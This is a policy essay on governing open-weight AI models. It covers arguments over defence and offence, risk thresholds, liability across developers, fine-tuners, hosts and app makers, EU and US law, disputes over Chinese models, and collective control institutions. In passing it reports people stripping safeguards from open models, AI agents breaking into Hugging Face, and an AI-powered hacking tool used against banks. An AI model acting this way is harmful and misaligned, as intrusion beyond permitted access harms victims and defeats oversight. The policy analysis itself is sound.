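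In a 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, Buterin suggested that hostility to open source becomes riskier if defence is feasible. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, yonathan_arbel, doubted that open models naturally favour defence, because people have deliberately removed the safeguards from many of them. But Buterin's argument depends on people building enough defences, some of which have little to do with AI, so it can hold even if some open models don't help defenders.

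The companies behind the July 2026 open letter argued more broadly that wide access to models helps people build safeguards and defences. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied a few days later. He agreed that open weights strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control, and he called models without dangerous abilities a public good. But he thought broad access to dangerous abilities was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders.

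Amodei's main example was biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He pointed to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up vaccine development during the Covid-19 pandemic. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to patients. An open model can speed up vaccine design much more than those later steps.

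Buterin's approach of building defences before an attack partly answers this. Clean air protects people against unidentified viruses, and companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. But these defences take money and time, and publishing a model doesn't provide them. If open models become dangerous before the defences are in place, Amodei's argument is stronger for biology. Defenders can have a greater advantage in software if they get the strongest tools first and make the repairs.

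Amodei also argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for safety, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be criminals. Instead, he wants to keep advanced chips from China, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He says his greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will overtake the United States in AI, and adds that it would not matter whether that government's models were open.

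These policies would also help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors. A uniform requirement could still burden open models more, since testers would have to assume that someone will remove the models' safeguards. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten found Anthropic's support for harmless open models ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

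Amodei thinks tests should decide whether an open model is too risky, and he mentions new training methods that could make open models safer. In one approach, the developer confines dangerous abilities to separate parts of the model and leaves those parts out of the release. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have shown this only on a small scale.

### A lower threshold for open models

Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open models, so their rules matter as much as Anthropic's. The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026, comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.2. It covers only open models at or near the frontier.

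Tse and colleagues judge a model by where people will use it, who might cause harm with it, what it makes possible, and how well society can withstand the harm. They count a release as dangerous when the first three together exceed what society can withstand. They conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer cannot choose or monitor its users. They also say developers should assess the most that a well-equipped attacker could get out of the weights, rather than how the model behaves on the day of release.

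The result places a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Judgement | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable even if someone alters the model | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable with precautions | Releases in stages, limits access, or offers an API while it decides about the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends the release |

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety checks. Staging gives defenders time to prepare, but its restrictions end once the weights are public.

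A leading open-weight developer helped write a framework under which some models should stay closed. But the framework is voluntary, and it relies on an overall judgement, with no formula for combining the four factors. A company eager to publish could easily overestimate how much harm society can absorb. That capacity also varies between countries, while a published model reaches all of them. A threshold that suits a country with good hospitals and well-defended networks may be too high for its neighbours. The *Singapore Consensus* treats the risks of open models as an area of mutual interest between states because the models spread across borders.

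### Would widespread means of harm bring mass surveillance?

Supporters of open release often want to prevent central control, but a disaster caused by an open model could produce more of it. Bostrom described an extreme version of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagined that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to use one, and ordinary policing would catch many of them too late. He hypothesised that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless societies become far better at preventing such acts and at global governance.

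Bostrom described one possible response, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI systems and officials watch the recordings for signs of an attack. He recognised that this could enable tyranny and did not recommend building it now. But he claimed that if a technology let any small group destroy a city, even people who value privacy might have to accept something like it.

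Open release could put such a technology in many hands at once, but falling training costs could also spread it. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 in 2031. If the estimate is right, keeping weights private delays the spread of an ability but doesn't prevent it, and the delay is useful mainly if people use it to build defences.

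One objection is that Bostrom's hypothesis is conditional. He did not show that a cheap, unstoppable weapon exists, and the biology experiments have not shown that open models provide one. Governments could use an imagined catastrophe to justify powers they want for other reasons. Kembery warns that excessive regulation, based on scarce evidence, could centralise power and weaken liberal democracy. *AI Frontiers* warns of "digital feudalism" if developers keep their best models behind paywalls because of speculative risks.

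Alexander would rather wait, because he expects criminals to cause serious damage with open models, and governments then to panic and ban them, long before anyone could destroy civilisation. He argues that bioterrorists have mostly been incompetent, and that AI will make them slightly more dangerous before it makes them vastly more dangerous. He admits that waiting might fail, because biological attacks are so rare, and AI progresses so fast, that the first AI-assisted attack could be a catastrophe.

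Surveillance creates its own danger. Whoever ran Bostrom's system could watch political opponents as easily as terrorists, and would have the kind of exclusive power that Forethought fears could enable a coup. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that a world government would make totalitarian rule more durable, because no free countries would remain to show people an alternative.

Such a system also might not work. Suppose that one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, is planning a catastrophic attack. A system that catches 99% of them still misses 80. If it also flags 0.1% of everyone else, it flags about 8 million innocent people, or roughly a thousand for every plotter it catches.

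Narrower controls avoid much of this. Screening DNA orders means watching a limited number of suppliers instead of everyone who might have downloaded a model. But screening works only if the attacker has to buy physical supplies, and someone attacking a computer network may need only the model's weights and a rented server.

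## Who answers for harm once a model has been released?

When an open model injures someone, the business that offered it to the public is usually the easiest party to hold responsible. The developer may have a good defence, and whoever altered the weights may be anonymous or have no money. Governments can still regulate the companies that host, sell or buy a published model, but they cannot reach every copy.

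### Accountability and the problem of many hands

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in 2007. People are accountable if they have to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. A company that publishes a frank account of its model's faults is accountable in this sense only if somebody can act on that account.

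When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result, and each can blame the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this common obstacle in 1980 and called it the problem of many hands.

A closed model is mostly under one company's control, but victims still have to find out which model harmed them. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face contained the attack and reported it to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem.

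An open model is easier to inspect but harder to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn in a joint report (2026) that people can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Unbundling AI Openness* that each component of an AI system has its own consequences for accountability. Inspection is limited because an investigator who has the weights may still lack the training data, and whoever ran the model holds any record of its conversations.

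### One wrong answer and six parties

Suppose Alder has published the weights of Wren. Petra, a hobbyist, fine-tunes the model on medical advice from web forums and uploads the result to a download site as MediWren. A hosting company compresses the weights to save money and sells access to them. A pharmacy chain builds an app on this service. A customer who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks the app whether he can take ibuprofen for his back. The app replies that he can, and he ends up in hospital with internal bleeding, a known danger of combining the two drugs.

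| Party | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, the developer | People would adapt Wren for medicine | Tested Wren on medical questions and published the results |
| Petra, the fine-tuner | Her data came from web forums | Asked a pharmacist to check the data, or warned against use by patients |
| Download site | Only what Petra wrote about the file | Asked for test results, or removed the file after complaints |
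| Hosting company | It had compressed the weights | Tested the compressed version and told its customers |
| Pharmacy chain | Patients would act on the answers | Tested the app and sent questions about drug combinations to a pharmacist |
| Customer | He was taking warfarin | Read the leaflet or asked a pharmacist |

The pharmacy chain was best placed to prevent the injury. The others could have made a wrong answer less likely, but only the chain could both see the danger clearly and send the question to a pharmacist.

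Open weights would help a court divide the blame, because an expert could put the same question to each version 1,000 times. Suppose the original Wren gives the dangerous answer 2 times, MediWren 60 times, and the compressed copy 90 times. Petra's fine-tuning then accounts for 58 of the 90 dangerous answers, and the compression for 30. If Petra had instead adapted a closed Wren through Alder's service, the expert would need Alder's cooperation, and Alder might already have retired that version. Even with open weights, the expert would still need the compressed file and the instructions that the app sent with each question, which the host and the pharmacy chain may not have kept.

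Civil courts commonly ask whether a party's conduct more likely than not caused the injury. Here, Petra's did. But if Alder, Petra and the host had each added 30 errors, no single contribution would pass that test, although together they caused the whole problem. Courts can sometimes hold several wrongdoers jointly liable instead, but the victim still has to find them and prove what each did. A judgment against Petra would also be worth little if she had no money or insurance.

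### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers and for businesses that use AI, but does not give victims a right to compensation. For some general-purpose models, developers who publish the weights and basic information about the model under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

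The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and the Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token of data. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would pass the limit after about 16 trillion tokens (10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion)). Moonshot trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 has probably passed the limit.

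Developers of such models, open or closed, must test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an open model, the duties the developer performs before release are the most useful.

Petra probably has no duties as a model developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and hardly any fine-tuning uses close to that much. The pharmacy app could face stricter rules, because software that advises patients about treatment may count as a medical device. The Act classifies many such devices as high-risk, though its duties for high-risk systems do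 not apply yet.

Compensation depends more on the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that its maker was careless. Courts can presume a defect if a company refuses to disclose evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A company cannot exclude this liability in its terms of use.

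The customer would therefore sue the pharmacy chain, which made the app. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This exemption should protect Petra, but it doesn't protect a business that builds such software into its own product. If Petra had sold MediWren, a court could have treated her as its manufacturer because she had substantially changed Wren.

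Alder's position is less certain. Companies often give things away for commercial reasons, so Alder might not qualify for the exemption just because it published the weights for free. But Alder could argue that Wren was not defective when it was released, and the expert's experiment would support that. The directive also excludes mere information, such as the text of an e-book, so courts will have to decide whether a file of weights is a product or a component of one.

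The download site has some protection under European law, which generally shields sites from liability for users' uploads until they know the material is illegal. The hosting company is more exposed because a court might treat its service as a component of the app, and the pharmacy chain could try to recover its losses under its contract with the company. The customer's carelessness could reduce his compensation, but he had little reason to doubt an app from his pharmacy.

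These rules may not cover Kimi K3's weights, which Moonshot published in July, although they would cover an app that a company builds on K3 and launches next year. They also exclude purely financial losses, so if a fraudster used an altered Wren to empty someone's bank account, the victim could not sue Alder under the directive.

If Wren were closed and the pharmacy chain had used it through Alder's API, the customer would still seek compensation from the chain first. But Alder would be a better second party to pursue, because it would have been paid to run the model and could have corrected it the day before.

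### What American law requires

In the United States, claims for injury depend mainly on state law. To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm. Mishcon de Reya knows of no precedent on whether a company is negligent if it releases a powerful open model that later enables a large attack. The developer would argue that the attacker's decision broke the chain of causation. The victim could reply that the misuse was foreseeable, since people routinely remove open models' safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee says that removing them from Zhipu's latest model costs a few thousand dollars in compute.

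Many states also have strict liability for defective products, but courts have hesitated to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopaedia to pick wild mushrooms. The court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's contents. A developer could compare its model to that book, though a model, unlike a book, can answer questions about a particular patient.

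In 2025, after a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over the app's design, but not over the ideas it expressed. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as an alleged component supplier, because the plaintiff said Google had played a substantial part in integrating its model into the app. The parties settled, so no trial tested these theories. Alder would have a better defence than Google, since it had no contact with the pharmacy chain.

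The people and companies that develop, modify or use a model could not easily blame the software for harm. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger misinformed by its chatbot, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a California law has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still blame one another, so the law does not solve the problem of assigning responsibility when many parties contributed to the harm.

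Since January 2026, another California law, SB 53, has required developers of frontier models to publish safety information and report critical incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and has no exemption for open weights. Its strictest duties, and fines of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Moonshot's annualised revenue of about $300 million in June would put it below that threshold, and California might not be able to enforce a fine against a company in Beijing anyway. Because the law targets catastrophes, it would not help a patient whom an app had misinformed about ibuprofen.

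A download site might rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from many claims over what their users post. Courts have not settled how it applies to model weights.

### Can a licence make people behave?

Suppose Wren's licence forbids medical use. Alder could sue Petra and the pharmacy chain for breaking it, but would first have to learn of the breach and be willing to pay for a lawsuit. The injured customer probably could not enforce the term, because he is not a party to the licence.

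A US appeals court confirmed in 2008 that the conditions of an open-source licence can be enforced through copyright. A person had written the software in that case, which controlled model railways, but training produces weights automatically, so copyright may not protect them. Without copyright, Alder would have to rely on contract, which, as Mishcon de Reya points out about terms of service, doesn't bind people who never agreed to it. Someone who received a renamed copy from a stranger might never have seen Alder's licence.

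Licences do more to protect developers. Most open-source licences state that the software comes without warranty and that its developers accept no liability. These terms can stop the pharmacy chain from recovering its losses from Alder or Petra, but they do not bind the customer. A company that builds on free weights therefore takes on a risk that a paid supplier might have shared.

### The dispute over Chinese open models

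American courts have no easy way to make a developer in China pay for harm, so officials have looked for other ways to control Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that they considered several in 2025, including putting Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist. Another was an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped these plans.

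Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). Between those dates, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought that some Chinese companies would almost certainly end up on the Entity List. He opposed banning Chinese models because they were cheap, ran on a company's own machines and had just helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in.

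Officials also considered barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting described in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The newspaper reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, though Anthropic denied wanting a ban. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against restrictions, and many companies signed the July open letter. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power.

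The administration backed down, at least temporarily. In August it completed a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the unpublished text explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared a few closed-model companies dominating AI more than it feared Chinese competition.

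But the government had already restricted its own use of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In an order dated 24 July, which it made public only in October, the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, as ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) reports. It does not apply to private businesses or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

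Many of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service, which collects personal data and runs on servers in China. An agency that ran the weights on its own machines could avoid those problems. But the models themselves may contain malware or other security flaws, according to another passage of the order quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies could ask for an exception within 60 days if they had a compelling reason.

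According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the US government had still not put any developer on the Entity List over distillation. Congress was considering wider limits on government purchases, and one defence bill would also cover models derived from Chinese ones by fine-tuning, distillation or compression.

On 20 November, the House committees reported that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy. They had sought documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The committees' chairmen compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to replace. The comparison is useful for judging the cost of waiting but less useful for judging dependence on the supplier, because a company that has a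 model's weights can keep using them without the developer, whereas Huawei's customers could not copy its equipment.

### What a ban could reach

A government can act at several points between a published model and the people who use it.

| Point of control | What a government could achieve | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public purchasing | Keep the model out of government offices | Private use |
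| Hosts and cloud companies | End the easiest access to large models | Foreign hosts and private machines |
| Download sites | Make the file harder to find | Existing copies and file-sharing networks |
| Businesses | Deter firms from knowingly using the model | Hidden use inside suppliers' products |
| Chips | Make it harder to train and run large models | Small models and chips already sold |

Commentators disagree about how effective such measures would be. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* calls a complete ban nearly impossible to enforce, because anyone can download the weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that wrongdoers would still need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights or a large cloud company to run them, and that an American ban could cover both.

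Tech Policy Press is partly right about the largest models, because few criminals have the machines to run them. But criminals could rent a server abroad, or load the weights onto an ordinary rented cloud machine without telling the provider, and they could run smaller models at home. A ban would therefore stop most legitimate users and inconvenience some criminals.

A ban would also have to cover altered copies. A download site can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code computed from the file, but changing a single weight produces a different hash. Investigators who have both sets of weights can often still detect that the models are related. If a company offers only a chat window, investigators have to infer the model's origin from its answers. Enforcing any ban on derived models would require knowing which models American organisations are running, and the House committees recommend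 finding this out.

Adding the Chinese developers to the Entity List might not cut off American access to their models, because the list mainly restricts exports to the companies on it. A source told Axios that a listing would effectively cut off access without a licence, but Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was already on the list when Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 model in July. A listing could still frighten cloud companies into dropping a model, even if the law did not require it.

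Purchasing rules are much easier to enforce, but they protect only the buyer. In February 2025, three South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers to protect their data. In autumn 2026, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, an attacker used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The ministries' rule was not meant to prevent such attacks, and even a nationwide ban would not have stopped an attacker who already had a copy of the model.

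The 2025 proposal to make hosts liable would have done the most for accountability, because it would have let victims of a security breach sue a company that was based in the United States and had money. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, has proposed a milder measure, under which the Commerce Department would set out good practice for cloud companies that test untrusted developers' models. Liable hosts could not easily pass the cost on to a developer in China, so they might charge more or drop the models, and large cloud companies could bear the risk more easily than small ones. Liability also would not affect anyone who ran a model privately.

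A full ban would give the closed developers more of the market. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban to the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for raising prices, and warns that other countries could retaliate. The comparison probably understates the harm to companies that have already fine-tuned a Chinese model.

Chips are easier to control than weights because they are scarce and traceable. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips in foreign data centres. The new rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). ABC News reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026)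 that the rule is meant to limit remote use of advanced American chips. It could slow the training of later Chinese models, but it doesn't restrict the use of Kimi K3 on a server in Texas.

The government with authority over a developer has the most control over future releases, because it can forbid a release before anyone has the file. In October, China proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models. If it applies such limits to open weights, American companies could lose access to future Chinese models even without a U.S. ban, but they would keep the ones they had already downloaded.

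## Which collective institutions could control powerful AI instead?

Collective control of AI is most practical before anyone publishes a model's weights. Training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips in a large data centre, which inspectors could find, but copying the finished weights takes only a disk and an internet connection. Governments have partly succeeded in controlling nuclear weapons, which require scarce physical material, and have mostly failed to control encryption, which anyone can copy.

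The main proposals for collective control of AI are vetted access to closed models, compulsory testing, publicly funded models, models that communities build for themselves, and international agreements. Most can work alongside open weights until someone wants to withdraw a released model.

### Uranium and encryption

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, prepared for the US State Department in March 1946, proposed that no country should own the means of making an atomic bomb. It concluded that leaving nuclear plants in national hands and sending inspectors would fail. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended.

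Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, an international authority would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, while licensing safer activities such as medical research. If a government seized one of the plants, other countries would know at once and have time to respond before the first bomb was ready.

The United States took a revised version to the United Nations that June. Under this version, the Americans would keep their bombs until the system was working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

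Countries later settled for the kind of inspection the plan had rejected. Under a treaty in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. Its inspectors count fuel, seal containers and install cameras. They base their checks on the agency's assumption that a country needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium for a first bomb.

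The system has failed several times. Iraq ran a secret programme alongside its declared sites, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade, and only nine had them in 2025. Inspections are part of the reason, along with military alliances that made a national bomb seem unnecessary.

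Attempts to control encryption went differently. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. During the investigation, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books and people abroad could scan the pages.

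Companies could export web browsers only if they weakened the encryption to a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student broke one in eight days on idle computers. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export keys, which left their American visitors open to attack too.

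Nobody can recall model weights once people have copied them, and the same was true of the encryption program PGP. But Phil Zimmermann could write PGP by himself, whereas building a frontier model takes a large organisation with many chips. Governments therefore have an opportunity to intervene before publication that they never had with encryption.

Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, but they have many harmless uses, and the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes. If the estimate of falling training costs that Kembery cites is right, a rule covering only the most expensive training runs would, within five years, miss much cheaper runs that produced equally capable models. Controlling chips can delay the spread of a dangerous ability for some years, but probably not for decades.

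### What makes shared control last

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people share resources that overuse can ruin, such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation water. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed such resources without the state or a private owner in charge, some of them for centuries. Many economists had assumed that one or the other was necessary.

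The Swiss village of Törbel is one of her examples. Under a rule from 1517, no villager could send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than they could feed through the winter. Only village citizens could use the pasture, so access to it had a boundary. Monitoring was easy because anyone could count the cows. A local official fined those who broke the rule and kept half the money, which gave him a reason to look for violations.

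Ostrom found eight features in the arrangements that lasted. Besides boundaries, monitoring and penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences, they had:

- rules that suited local conditions
- a say in the rules for the people who had to follow them
- cheap ways to settle disputes
- governments that respected their right to organise
- for large resources, small groups nested inside larger ones

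Unlike grazing a shared pasture, downloading a model's weights doesn't use them up, so nobody needs to ration copies. But people can still use up other things that open AI depends on, such as public computing time and volunteers' patience. One developer's release can also make a whole community less safe if it lets strangers attack everyone's networks.

Open release has none of Ostrom's first three protections. Anyone can use the model, and nobody can see what users do or expel them. That is a sensible way to share something harmless that never runs out, but if a model can break into hospitals' computers, the people at risk cannot enforce any rule they agree on.

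### Vetted access

Structured access keeps the boundary by keeping the weights private. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* considers less risky ways to get three benefits that people expect from open release: outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control.

How much access researchers need to scrutinize a model depends on their work. Measuring how often it gives dangerous answers requires only sending it questions. Studying whether training can make it safer requires fine-tuning it, and studying its inner workings requires nearly full access to the weights. A developer could provide the first two kinds of access through a special research API. For the third, it could let a few researchers download the weights after vetting their plans and funding, and mark each copy to trace any leak.

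The paper also recommends releasing a model in stages and watching what happens. If the developer has to add many safeguards between stages, publishing the weights would be dangerous, because users could remove those safeguards. Developers can also pay members of the public to report faults. In an early trial, OpenAI received more than 1,500 reports for $20,000 in prizes, though they contained little that its own testers had missed.

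Government testers already have access of this kind, but on the companies' terms. Britain's AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it then fixed a problem with the safeguards, but AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had only the company's word that the fix worked. With open weights, AISI could have tested the final version for as long as it liked, but it would have been too late to prevent the release.

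The main weakness of vetted access is that the developer usually does the vetting. A company with more requests than it can handle may favour researchers it knows, or those likely to help its business. Outsiders may not know what to ask for, because only the developer knows what the model can do. The company programmes of 2026 had this problem. An approved list can also leave out people with an urgent need, such as Hugging Face's defenders during the July break-in.

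*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* suggests that an independent body with members from several fields, rather than the developer, should choose which researchers get access to a model. In 2023 it named Britain's new Frontier AI Taskforce as a candidate. The Taskforce became AISI, which tests models but does not decide who else may study them. An independent body could also approve hospitals and security teams for access before an emergency. But it would need the power to overrule the developer, and companies are unlikely to grant that voluntarily.

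### Licences and compulsory tests

A government can require developers to pass tests or obtain a licence before they release a model. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in the early debates.

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, showed how hard it is to write such a law for open models. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the resulting dispute over how the bill would affect open-source development. Legislators limited the duty to copies under the developer's control, but the governor vetoed the bill. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had narrower laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

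Pressure for a federal AI safety law grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September OpenAI asked Congress for independent assessment and compulsory tests before release (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told the Senate that the government, not AI companies, should set binding standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to set stricter rules than Congress.

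*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December, when none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The last column of the table applies each bill's general rules to a developer that wants to publish its weights.

| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could do | Likely effect on open weights |
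|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Set safety standards, block a release, limit the growth of capabilities | Tests before publication, and perhaps before the developer uses the model itself |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Refuse to license a model | No publication without approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards | Publication allowed unless the government steps in first |

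An earlier bill, from 2025, would have banned the deployment of the largest models unless their developers complied with a federal testing programme. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill counted an open-source release as deployment. In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" but do not mention open weights.

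Timing matters much more for open models than for closed ones, because an emergency order issued after an open model's release could do little more than stop the developer from distributing further copies. The SAFE AI Act would provide emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of task that closed models can handle keeps doubling every 5.5 months, the rate Mozilla estimated, it would grow nearly tenfold in those 18 months.

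Other rules would also apply unevenly to closed and open models. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which a developer can maintain over a model it runs itself but not over copies on other people's servers. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, listed unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Under that wording, a company would have to report the theft of its weights, but publishing them deliberately would not count as an incident because nobody's access would be unauthorised.

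*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government agencies sort AI models into hazard levels and require stronger safeguards at higher levels, an approach it borrows from the Energy Department's regulation of nuclear facilities. Harmless open models could then escape most of the rules. But outsiders can move a published model up a level by fine-tuning it, while a nuclear facility would have to be rebuilt to change levels.

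How well licensing works depends on the licensing authority. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. A private assessor that depends on a few large clients has a reason to be lenient. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required Congress's auditors to report each year on whether the assessors were still independent.

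Companies may also use regulation against their competitors. If the required tests cost $5 million, they add 1% to the cost of a model that took $500 million to train, but 50% to the cost of one that took $10 million. A threshold that exempts smaller models solves much of this problem, and the American bills target frontier models. The threshold would have to depend on measured abilities as well as cost, or it would exempt cheap models that had become dangerous.

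Large companies can benefit from weak laws as well as strict ones. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress leaked to the press. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, might have made dangerous releases legally harder to stop, and could have prevented tougher rules later. Critics who suspect Anthropic of wanting to use regulation to eliminate its open competitors would have expected a stricter bill.

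### Public AI

Governments can also build or run AI themselves. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that published weights do little for most people until somebody pays for the computing, adapts the model and builds a usable service around it. They compare open models to a library where the books are free, but the collection has grown so large that in practice only people who can afford a private guide can find and read them.

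Tan and colleagues propose "public AI", which has four parts: public money for running and adapting models as well as training them, access for people outside the big technology companies, control by institutions that answer to the public, and commitments from private companies on openness and safety. Governments have tried several versions. India pays private firms to provide models and compute. New York State shares computing among universities. Sweden trained GPT-SW3 for the Nordic languages. Tan and colleagues also count China's close direction of its private companies as a form of public AI, though it gives citizens much less say.

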